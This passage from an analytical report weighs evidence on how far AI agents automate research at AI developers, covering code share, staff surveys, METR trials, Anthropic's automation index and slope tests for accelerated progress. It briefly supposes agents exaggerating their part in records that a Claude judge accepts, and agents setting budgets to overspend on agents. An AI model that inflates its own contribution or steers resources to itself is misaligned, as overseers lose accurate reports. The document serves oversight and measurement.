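Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. Claude already wrote most of Anthropic's code when code output was 2.5 times the baseline, and people who have used both generations of models don't find the newer ones much more verbose. The result depends more on β, the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. If β was 30%, eight times the code gives 1.9 times the output, and if it was 70%, 4.3 times.

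Kwa also worries about code of so little value that nobody would have written it by hand, such as a METR tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Anthropic has similar cases. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they didn't save the company four years of planned work. After allowing for all this, Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents multiply a researcher's output by about 2.5.

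### Experiments and questions to colleagues

Counting experiments comes closer to measuring research than counting lines of code does. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Use of Codex grew along with them. However, OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly, and more compute lets people run more experiments without any help from AI.

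The number of experiments per active experimenter leaves out researchers who ran none, so it could rise because people who run only a few stop altogether. It also rises if an agent splits one large experiment into ten small ones, or repeats a run that failed because of a programming error. An organization could correct for some of this by also reporting experiments per unit of compute. If each experimenter runs twice as many experiments with twice the compute, this second figure stays the same, and the extra compute is enough to explain the increase. The best figure would be the number of experiments that led to a change in the next model, but someone would have to trace each change back to the experiments behind it.

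OpenAI also counts new posts in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. Posts have fallen, and to the company's knowledge the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Attendance at its teams' office hours has also fallen. Unlike with tokens or code, nobody has a reason to inflate this count, and it relates to a real delay in research, since researchers can't continue while they wait for an answer. But people might also ask less because the infrastructure has become more reliable or because they ask a colleague privately. The count also doesn't measure whether the agents' answers were right.

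### From code to finished software

Studies outside AI laboratories have followed AI's contribution further along the production process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did afterwards. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: code autocompletion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

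| What the researchers counted | Relative to similar developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The developers wrote seventeen times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They also found that the number of new apps rose overall across four online stores for apps and browser extensions, but the total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores. Either the additional apps are mostly poor, or customers need longer to find them.

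These findings raise a problem for Kwa's estimate. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. When it is low, more of one input is of little use without more of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. Kwa argues that the elasticity between coding and other research work must be at least about 0.5. At 0.3, he calculates, Anthropic's researchers would have to write code 114 times as fast as before and spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which he finds implausible.

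One elasticity concerns successive stages of production, and the other how a researcher divides the day. But Kwa's argument depends on researchers choosing their tasks rationally, writing more code only if it is worth the time. If they also write code because it has become easy and fun, as he concedes they may, the eightfold figure no longer rules out a low elasticity. Much of the additional code could then be waiting for human attention.

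Demirer and colleagues' data leave out software that companies build for their own use, which includes most of an AI developer's research code. A study by He and colleagues could observe such work directly. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company they studied set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many.

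That total includes changes that affected everyone at the company. To separate them from the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of other developers in the same months. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold rise in output. The gain started at about 12% when a developer began to use AI and grew with experience. Two stricter statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of them too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

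A public target gives people a reason to game the metric, so He and colleagues checked for signs of gaming. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces. The developers also worked slightly more days, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make deliberate gaming unlikely, but they do not measure the value of the additional code.

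The count also missed a change in how the company reviewed its code. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers filled much of the gap. Developers did not reverse earlier changes at a higher rate, which is reassuring, but this is a crude test of quality that would miss slow-growing problems. Similar changes may be happening elsewhere. In the public code of AI developers, *Comprehension Audits* found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request.

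A better measure of use for an AI-run organization would count finished work that passes an independent check. A benefits agency could record how many software changes its AI agents complete, how many a reviewer accepts, and how many are still in use after three months. It should publish these numbers with the share of changes that a person reviewed, because an acceptance rate means little if the agents approve their own work.

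### Staff surveys

Surveys can cover things that logs don't record, such as whether a conversation with an AI system saved someone from a bad experiment. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

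A survey of 132 of the company's engineers in late 2025 found a reported productivity gain of 50%, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. The surveys covered different staff and may have asked different questions, so the rise from 1.5 times to four times in a few months may not reflect a real acceleration. To measure a trend, an organization has to ask the same people the same question each time.

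The wording can change the answer a lot. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. Value is how much more the person's work is worth to their team with AI. The two differ when people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive data display that isn't important to the project. The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the value question. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents think of the tasks they now do when they answer, which would raise their estimates.

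METR's sample wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR also doubted the highest answers. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold value or more, and METR was confident that the two whose public work it could see had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they know how wrong such estimates have been. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people who use the tools. In its review, METR (2026) also criticizes Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in a risk report.

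### METR's trials

The best-known evidence against self-reports is METR's early 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster, a gap of about 40 percentage points.

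The tools from that trial are long out of date, so its 19% is no guide to what agents do today. Developers' beliefs may still differ from measured results, but nobody has been able to measure the gap again with the same precision. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took the original developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

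METR considers these results unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long a task took, because they worked on something else while they waited.

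METR plans to try shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It has also considered assigning each person to use AI for all their work or for none of it. That would stop developers from holding back the tasks that suit AI best, but the people who rely on AI most would be even less likely to sign up.

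## Rating how much of the research work AI does

Analysts can avoid METR's recruitment problem by listing the tasks that make up AI research and rating how much of each task AI does and how closely people direct it. Unlike token counts, these ratings describe who does the work and who makes the decisions. They don't measure how much faster research goes, since the tasks left to people can still limit the overall speed.

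### Epoch AI's task list

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks. For the United States, they rely on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains why O\*NET's descriptions are too broad for tracking AI research. The closest occupation to a researcher at a leading AI developer is computer and information research scientist, whose first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions that involve hardware and software. That covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. If AI took over the debugging but not the choice of experiments, the description would fit just as well.

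Epoch AI also wanted a more detailed list of tasks because of how experts forecast AI progress. Many of them extend past growth in compute or time horizons to the point where AI can do AI research. With compute, the forecaster has to guess how much would match a top researcher. Time horizons are a closer measure of research ability, but the tests behind them leave out much of the job, such as coordinating five projects in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. With a list of tasks, an analyst can check which parts of the job a rising test score covers.

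Epoch AI's list, published in June 2026, has over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. Epoch AI compiled it by reviewing earlier studies and brainstorming. The fourth category, "Run", includes several tasks each for monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of processors healthy, and keeping the service that answers users reliable. Epoch AI split a task wherever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It divided work that depends on research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe, especially finely because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do it.

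Epoch AI then rated every task on a scale from 0 to 5, which Anthropic and others call automation levels.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for instance with looking things up or polishing text | The same work as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
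| 3 | Does large parts | Direct it closely, make the decisions and join the parts together |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the result |
| 5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

The step from level 3 to level 4 probably matters most for oversight. At level 3 a person makes the decisions during the work, while at level 4 the AI makes most of them before a person approves the result. The scale doesn't distinguish careful review from cursory approval, so two organizations could both report level 4 work when only one of them knows what its agents are doing.

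Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and invites researchers to correct them. It also warns that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before AI progress sped up dramatically. Some tasks may disappear, such as writing memos to summarize findings, which AI systems might share another way. Future systems might also improve in ways that look nothing like present research, and a list based on how people work would miss that progress entirely. This is a serious limitation for an AI-run organization, whose agents have little reason to work the way people do.

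### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic published its compute shares along with a measurement on Epoch AI's scale, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype. According to 박정환's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute wrote the announcement, and the company held a workshop where outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measurements.

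Anthropic took the scale from Epoch AI but drew up its own list of tasks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records for July 2026, including Slack messages. It sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, made up of 378 specific categories, averaging about 40 sampled tasks each, and 164 broader groups that contain them. Claude then investigated how the tasks had been done and how much AI had contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

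A sample drawn from records will include dull but frequent jobs that nobody would think to list when brainstorming, such as repairing a broken internal tool. But records miss some work, as when two researchers talk for an hour and decide not to run an expensive experiment, without mentioning it in Slack. People probably do most of this unrecorded work, so the sample is likely to overstate AI's share somewhat.

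On the index, 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work was at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. So at least 64% was at level 3, where Claude does large parts of a task and a person directs it closely.

These results are compatible with Claude writing more than 80% of the company's merged code. If a researcher specifies each step and checks each result, the task is still at level 3 even when Claude writes all the code. The share of AI-written code was already high when almost no work had reached level 4, so the index could still measure further change when the code share had little room left to rise.

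### What the 26% is a share of

To say that AI leads 26% of the work, an analyst has to decide how much each task counts. News reports on the index call the figure a share of Anthropic's AI R&D work, but they don't explain the weights. The choice can change the result completely, as this invented research department shows:

| Kind of work | Level | Share of tasks | Share of staff time | Share of compute |
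|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing failed jobs | 4 | 50% | 15% | 5% |
| Writing experiment code | 3 | 30% | 35% | 15% |
| Running large training jobs | 3 | 5% | 10% | 75% |
| Choosing what to study | 2 | 15% | 40% | 5% |

Only the repairs are at level 4. They make up 50% of the work by number of tasks, 15% by staff time, 5% by compute, and 25% if each kind of work counts equally. All four figures are correct, but they would lead to very different news reports.

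If Anthropic counted its 378 specific categories equally, Claude led about 98 of them in August and at most three in February. Equal weighting makes a category with a few minor tasks count as much as designing the next model's training.

Some weights also change as AI takes over. If the weights are based on task counts, and agents make repairs so easy that the department does ten times as many, repairs become 91% of its tasks even though nobody has handed over any other kind of work. If the weights are based on current staff time, repairs instead count for less as agents get better at them, because people spend less time on a task once AI leads it.

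An organization could avoid both problems by measuring how its researchers divide their time in one period, before AI leads much of the work, and using those shares as weights in later editions. Chan and colleagues already recommend recording this division of time. The organization would have to report new kinds of work separately, because they would have no weight from that period. Publishing the levels for each category would be better still, since readers could then apply their own weights.

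### The figure for February

Anthropic sampled its tasks from July's records but also reports levels for other months. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, notes that the company's chart goes back to August 2025. A natural way to produce such a chart is to keep July's categories constant and look for evidence of how people did the same kinds of work in earlier months, but this could distort the trend.

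One problem is work that agents created. Suppose 26 of July's 100 categories are at level 4, and 15 of these are new kinds of work, such as tidying up after other agents. In February those 15 would count as work that AI did not lead, because nobody was doing it. AI leads 11 of the 85 older categories, or 13%, so the headline figure of 26% would be double the share of earlier work that AI had taken over. Work that AI made unnecessary between February and July would also cause an error, because it would be missing from July's list.

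The records may also contain less evidence of AI's work in earlier months. When engineers first tried agents, they may have mentioned them in passing or not at all, whereas by July the agents were writing many of the records themselves. A rater looking for traces of AI would then find fewer in February, even in tasks where AI did just as much of the work.

The rise is striking partly because the index reports the share of work above a threshold. Suppose that 30% of the work was at level 2 in February, 69% at level 3 and 1% at level 4, and that by August the shares were 8%, 66% and 26%. The average level rises from 2.7 to 3.2, about half a step, while the share at level 4 grows 26-fold. The average is not a better measure, because the steps on the scale may not be equally large. But many tasks may have been close to level 4 in February, and a modest improvement in the models could have moved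 them to level 4 at about the same time.

For the same reason, forecasts based on the index are shaky. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to full automation by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the type of curve used. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 50% around February 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same points, which is a common pattern when people adopt a new technology, passes 50% in October 2026 and reaches about 90% by February. The index also contains no level 5 work, so there is no trend to extend for the last step to full automation.

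### Claude as investigator and judge

The index has Claude rate Claude's work, a weakness it shares with Anthropic's research-direction test. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. Splitting the job between an investigator and a separate judge helps a little, because the judge isn't defending its own research into the task. But both are Claude models and are likely to share blind spots. The judge also depends on what the investigator found, and if an agent's record exaggerates the agent's part in a task, both may accept the exaggeration.

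A simple formula shows how much the judge's mistakes could matter:

measured share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

The hit rate is the fraction of real level 4 work that the judge recognizes, and the false alarm rate is the fraction of other work that it wrongly puts at level 4. With a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, a measured share of 26% corresponds to a true share of 20%. If the false alarm rate is 1% instead, the same measured share corresponds to a true share of about 28%.

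February's figure is somewhat reassuring. If the judge had mistaken 10% of ordinary work for level 4, the measured share would have been at least about 10%, even if AI had led nothing. It was below 1%, so the judge's false alarm rate that month must also have been below about 1%. Applying this to August assumes that the judge was equally accurate in both months, which is doubtful. Work that is clearly at level 2 or 3 is easy to rate, and by August much more of the work was probably close to the border with level 4.

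Anthropic could test this by asking the people who supervised the work to rate a random sample without seeing the judge's answers. With 400 tasks, the margin of error on the share at level 4 would be about four percentage points, small enough to detect a serious bias. People also make mistakes when rating their own work, and they may not remember who suggested what. METR says that much of the redacted evidence it viewed at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, so raters will probably disagree sometimes. A judge built by another company would be a useful further check.

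The judge can also change between editions. According to Mint, Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly. If it uses its newest Claude as judge each time, a stricter or more lenient model could move the index even if the work stays the same. Anthropic can prevent this by keeping the old judge and having both versions rate the same tasks.

### What OpenAI's agents spend their tokens on

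OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to break down its coding agents' output. Research and infrastructure code dominated, and high-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the tokens. This breakdown shows how the agents' activity is spread across kinds of work, whereas Anthropic's index rates how independently AI does each kind.

People probably still do the planning, since OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, but planning's small share of tokens is weak evidence for this because plans are short. If an agent writes a plan of 1,000 tokens and then generates a million tokens to carry it out, planning is about 0.1% of the total. The share would be just as small if agents chose every experiment in the company.

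An organization could find out who plans its experiments by tracing a sample of them back to the person or agent that proposed each one. This would take effort, because an idea often comes from a long exchange in which a researcher asks for suggestions, rejects most of them and combines two others. Rating the AI's contribution to each experiment's plan from 0 to 5 would describe such cases better than a yes or no.

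### Tasks that agents finish without help

More than half of the successes that OpenAI's agents had on four- to eight-hour tasks needed human help. So even if the agents eventually succeeded at every one of these tasks, they finished fewer than half of them unaided. The length of task they completed unaided half the time was therefore under four hours. Several months earlier, METR's tests of the strongest public models gave time horizons of 12 hours and more.

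Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that the length of task agents could handle without help stayed near 15 minutes. This seems to contradict Anthropic's index, in which the share of work led by AI grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

The two findings come from different companies, but both could be true of the same company. At level 4 a person may still correct the AI's course, so an eight-hour task with two interventions can qualify. Naam's figure covers work that needs no such help, which is closer to level 5, and the index found no level 5 work either. Agents may have become much better at long tasks with occasional guidance while remaining unreliable on their own. If so, an organization that tracked only unaided work would miss most of the change, and one that tracked only level 4 could overestimate how well its agents would do without supervision.

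Researchers sometimes intervene when the agent could have finished without help, either because they changed their minds halfway through or because stepping in is quicker than waiting for the agent to find its own mistake. Logging the reason for each intervention would separate these cases from those where the agent needed help. Counting interventions per hour of work would also help, since an eight-hour task offers far more occasions to intervene than a 15-minute task.

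### From tasks to whole projects

Rating AI on a list of tasks can't establish whether it could carry out a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Much of the agents' work would probably rate highly on Epoch AI's scale, since they completed it without people writing the code. The failure appeared only when experts in the subject judged the finished research.

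This can happen even when an agent is good at every step. An agent that does each step acceptably 90% of the time will get through a ten-step project without a serious mistake only about 35% of the time, if the mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them. Research projects also depend on judgments that aren't part of any single step, such as recognizing that a result is too weak to support the claim.

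Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate. Even if agents could satisfy the original authors three times out of four, they would fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. The authors may also have preferred their own approach, although they were better placed than anyone else to notice a flaw. The case studies are best treated as a reason to check finished projects as well as task ratings. An organization could do this with little effort by giving its agents a few questions each year that its researchers have already answered but not published.

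### Ratings in an organization run by AI

Anthropic's procedure sampled only model-development work. To look for self-improvement outside an AI-run organization's research budget, an overseer could adapt the procedure by sampling tasks from every department and classifying each one by its effect. If 40 out of 1,000 sampled tasks come from the team that develops the organization's AI, and another 80 in claims processing and technical support also improve that AI, then two thirds of the self-improvement tasks are done outside the team officially responsible for them.

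The overseer should draw each sample from new records and keep the old categories for comparison. It can then report what share of tasks fits none of them. If that share rises from 2% to 15% in a year, the agents are doing more work that the list doesn't describe, which is what Epoch AI warned about.

Like the share of AI-written code, the index would have little room to rise in such an organization. The overseer would learn more from a record of which decisions still need a person's approval and how often that person refuses. Comparing levels across kinds of work would also help. If agents still need approval to change a letter to claimants but can retrain the model that drafts it without approval, the organization has put its controls in the wrong place.

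## Deciding whether the organization's own AI caused faster growth

AI can take over research tasks without speeding up the research, so the rise in Anthropic's automation index to 26% does not show whether the company's models are improving sooner than they otherwise would. To find out, an organization has to check its capability scores for evidence that its models are improving faster than before. It also needs evidence that its own AI is responsible, since doubling its compute or copying a competitor's method would speed it up too. AI-attributable acceleration is the part of a speedup that would not have happened without the organization's own AI. Nobody can observe it directly, because it depends on how fast the same organization would have gone without that AI.

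### Testing for a change of slope

An analyst can plot each model's score on a capability index against the date of its first internal use and fit a straight line. The slope is the pace of improvement in points a year. To look for a change, the analyst fits separate lines to the older and newer models and compares the difference between the slopes with its standard error, the typical size of an error due to chance. A difference of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance.

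Suppose an organization brings four new models into use, two months apart, and each score has an error of 1.5 points. The standard error of the slope is

standard error = error of one score ÷ √(sum of the squared distances of the dates from their average)

The four dates lie 0.25, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.25 years from their average. The squares of these distances add up to 0.139, and the square root of that is 0.373, so the standard error of the new slope is 1.5 ÷ 0.373, or about 4 points a year. If the old slope was 15 points a year and known precisely, and the new one is 30, the difference is almost four standard errors, so the organization can detect a doubling in about half a year. A rise from 15 to 20 is barely more than one standard error after six months, and it would take about ten months of new models to reach two.

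During the half-year wait, the organization's AI gains 15 points at the higher pace, as much as it used to gain in a year. More frequent models would not shorten the wait much. With a new model each month over the same half year, the standard error of the slope falls only from 4.0 to 3.4, because the length of the period matters more than the number of scores in it. More precise tests would help more, because halving the error of each score halves the standard error.

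The calculation also understates the uncertainty. If the old slope comes from only four models too, the standard error of the difference is 5.7, and the doubling is 2.6 standard errors instead of almost four. Models also deviate from the trend for reasons unrelated to testing, such as an unusually large training run. If they typically lie 3 points from the line, the standard error of the new slope doubles to 8, and a real doubling of the pace could be mistaken for chance.

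The analyst also has to choose the date when the old trend line ends and the new one begins. Anyone who tries every possible date and reports the one with the biggest difference will find accelerations that are not there. It is safer to choose the date in advance, based on something other than the scores, such as when agents began to write most of the research code.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

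Anthropic applies a test of this kind to its own version of the capability index. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the trend line through the company's earlier models. Anthropic's estimate of the change in slope depended heavily on when it assumed the change began. If the change began with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

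The larger figure rests on very little data, since Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6 by only two months. The slope of a line through two models released that close together has a standard error of about 13 points a year, even if each score is accurate to 1.5 points. The estimate also depends on the dates used. Todd counts the jump as about six months of progress in two, or three times the usual pace, but adds that it would be six months in three if the model took another month to reach the public.

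Todd considers four explanations for the jump. The score could be a fluke, or the unusually large training run discussed earlier could have brought future progress forward. AI might have learned general skills of planning and correcting its own errors, which would let it keep improving quickly on long tasks. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they now progress about three times as fast. He finds the first two most plausible, because the models available during Mythos Preview's development seemed to raise productivity too little to explain the jump.

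Part of the dispute came from a chart by Naam on which Mythos Preview appeared to be on trend. Some readers thought this showed a conflict between Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's. But a comment under Todd's essay explains that Naam's chart converts Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. Naam's chart and Anthropic's therefore use the same measurements but compare Mythos Preview with different models. It was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but about where one would expect the best model in the industry to be.

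Both can be true if Anthropic had fallen behind its competitors and then caught up. The company's own series is the right one for an overseer to watch, because a slow developer whose AI speeds up its research might never take the lead. But a company that is catching up can use methods that already work elsewhere, so part of its acceleration may come from those methods rather than from its own AI.

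Not all the models that followed Mythos Preview shared its jump. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, scored about 1 point above it. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document on capabilities and risks that a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was also on the old trend. Opus 5 was the first of the smaller Opus models to rise above that trend. Its score of 162.1 was the company's highest, but Claude Mythos 5 had scored 161.3, and each score was uncertain by about four points. Anthropic did not interpret this as a further change of slope, though it called the evidence inconclusive.

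Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 had no effect on Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration, because the company calculates it only from models that it counts as advancing its frontier. This rule is reasonable for measuring how capable the best available researcher is. But the gap of 5.8 points equals about five months of progress at the old pace, so for five months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic could have released one model after another on the old trend without lowering the estimate. An organization should publish the slope for all its models next to the slope for those that advance its frontier.

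The best evidence against a fluke is METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, which also draws on the unreleased models that came later. Even the lower end of its interval, 1.5, is a large change that one lucky score could not have produced. METR is also confident that training compute was not the cause, which counts against the idea that Anthropic had simply spent more on one round of training.

### The faster trend of 2024

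A developer's models can start improving twice as fast without much help from AI. The industry's best scores have improved twice as fast since April 2024, according to Epoch AI. That was almost a year before the first version of Claude Code, so developers' own AI can't have done much to cause the change. A more likely cause is that people invented models that reason at length before they answer.

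Because this earlier change was so large, the choice of baseline matters. An overseer who compared 2025 with 2023 would have found that the pace had doubled and might have attributed this to self-improvement, but the industry's pace has changed little since late 2024. OpenAI's best scores, for instance, rose at almost exactly the industry's post-2024 rate between August 2025 and September 2026. So if Anthropic's models did speed up in late 2025, a discovery that every developer shared at the same time is an unlikely explanation. The cause was probably something within the company, or the company had caught up with others.

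### Other causes of faster progress

An organization may improve its AI faster because of its own AI, but also because it has more compute, more staff, better or cheaper data, or a method discovered elsewhere. All of these have been growing at AI developers, so research would have expanded quickly even without AI agents writing code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the staff of leading developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

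The same work contains a method for dividing the growth of research effort among its inputs. If an organization spends its budget efficiently, the share of spending on an input shows roughly how much a 1% increase in that input adds to total effort. An input with 30% of the spending adds 0.3%. In this invented research department, effort slightly more than doubles in a year:

| Input | Share of research spending | Growth over the year | Effect on total effort |
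|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30% | 1.5 times | 1.5^0.3 = 1.13 |
| Compute for experiments | 60% | 2 times | 2^0.6 = 1.52 |
| Running AI agents | 10% | 10 times | 10^0.1 = 1.26 |
| All three | 100% | | 2.16 |

Agent use rose tenfold during the year, but this added only about a quarter to the department's research effort, while compute for experiments added half. Without the additional agents, effort would have grown 1.7-fold.

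This method has two weaknesses for an AI-run organization. It counts how long the agents ran but not how much each one improved, so it can understate AI's contribution. It also assumes that whoever sets the budget buys agents only as long as they are worth the money. If the agents set the budget and overspend on agents, their inflated share of spending will make them look more useful than they are.

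Better data is harder to classify as an effect of AI or a rival cause. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and they expect AI systems to help design future reinforcement learning environments. If agents build those environments, the better data is one way AI speeds up its own development, so an analyst should subtract the effect of data only when the organization bought it from a supplier.

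An organization can also ask the people who made an advance how they did it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed those involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. Interviews work well for a single big idea, but they are likely to miss a gain that comes from thousands of slightly faster bug fixes, since nobody remembers those as the reason a model improved.

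### How much the remaining work limits the speed

Even perfect automation of one part of the research leaves the other parts as slow as before. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as it used to, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI instantly did the 26% of Anthropic's research that it leads, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so the research overall would be at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If AI made 90% of the work twice as fast, the research overall would be about 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.45)). AI can double the overall speed only if it works on more than half of the research, however fast it is.

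The fraction p has to be a share of the time the work took before AI, which the 26% may not be. The formula also assumes that people do the same mix of work as before and that each step starts only after the previous one ends. In practice, people do more of the tasks that have become faster. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the formula gives a speed-up of about 1.8. Kwa's estimate for the same case was 2.8, because he assumes researchers can partly make up for slow thinking by writing more code, for instance to try ideas they would otherwise have argued about.

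Anthropic thinks the remaining human work may hold research back less than it seems. Big ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people spend nearly all their time choosing directions, each of them can steer much more work than before. But Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. The formula would predict this, and the software company that He and colleagues studied is an early example, because the load on each reviewer there doubled.

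Research also has to wait for experiments, so progress speeds up less than researchers do. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, estimated that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Because progress also needs compute, Todd estimates that this would speed up AI progress by only about 1.2 times. If the relationship is a power law, those figures imply that progress doubles when researchers become about six times as productive. Anthropic estimated at the release of Mythos Preview that a doubling would take a much larger gain, roughly ten times the fourfold gain that its staff reported.

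The gap between six times and forty times matters more than most of the measurements. The staff's fourfold gain would mean progress about 1.7 times as fast on Todd's conversion and about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to find out which is right. A developer could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or save money by using AI agents as the extra labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. A gain of about 30% from twice the researchers would match Todd's conversion, and a gain of about 14% would match Anthropic's.

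### Anthropic's threshold of a twofold acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated AI research. The company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automated research. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that is attributable to AI.

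According to the Opus 5 system card, the company checks the slope of its capability index. It also combines estimates of staff productivity with records of how much of its research relies on AI, but publishes few of these figures for competitive reasons. In July it concluded that AI had provided a meaningful acceleration, concentrated in engineering and not in research judgement, but less than a sustained doubling. A large practical advance would be expected to increase staff use of AI, but use did not rise noticeably when Opus 5 arrived.

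To judge whether a model could replace its researchers, Anthropic relies mainly on the experience of staff who use the model before release. Todd describes an earlier survey of 18 researchers about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Nobody had thought so about Opus 4.6. In its system card of 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that it had not observed a sustained doubling attributable to AI and that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones.

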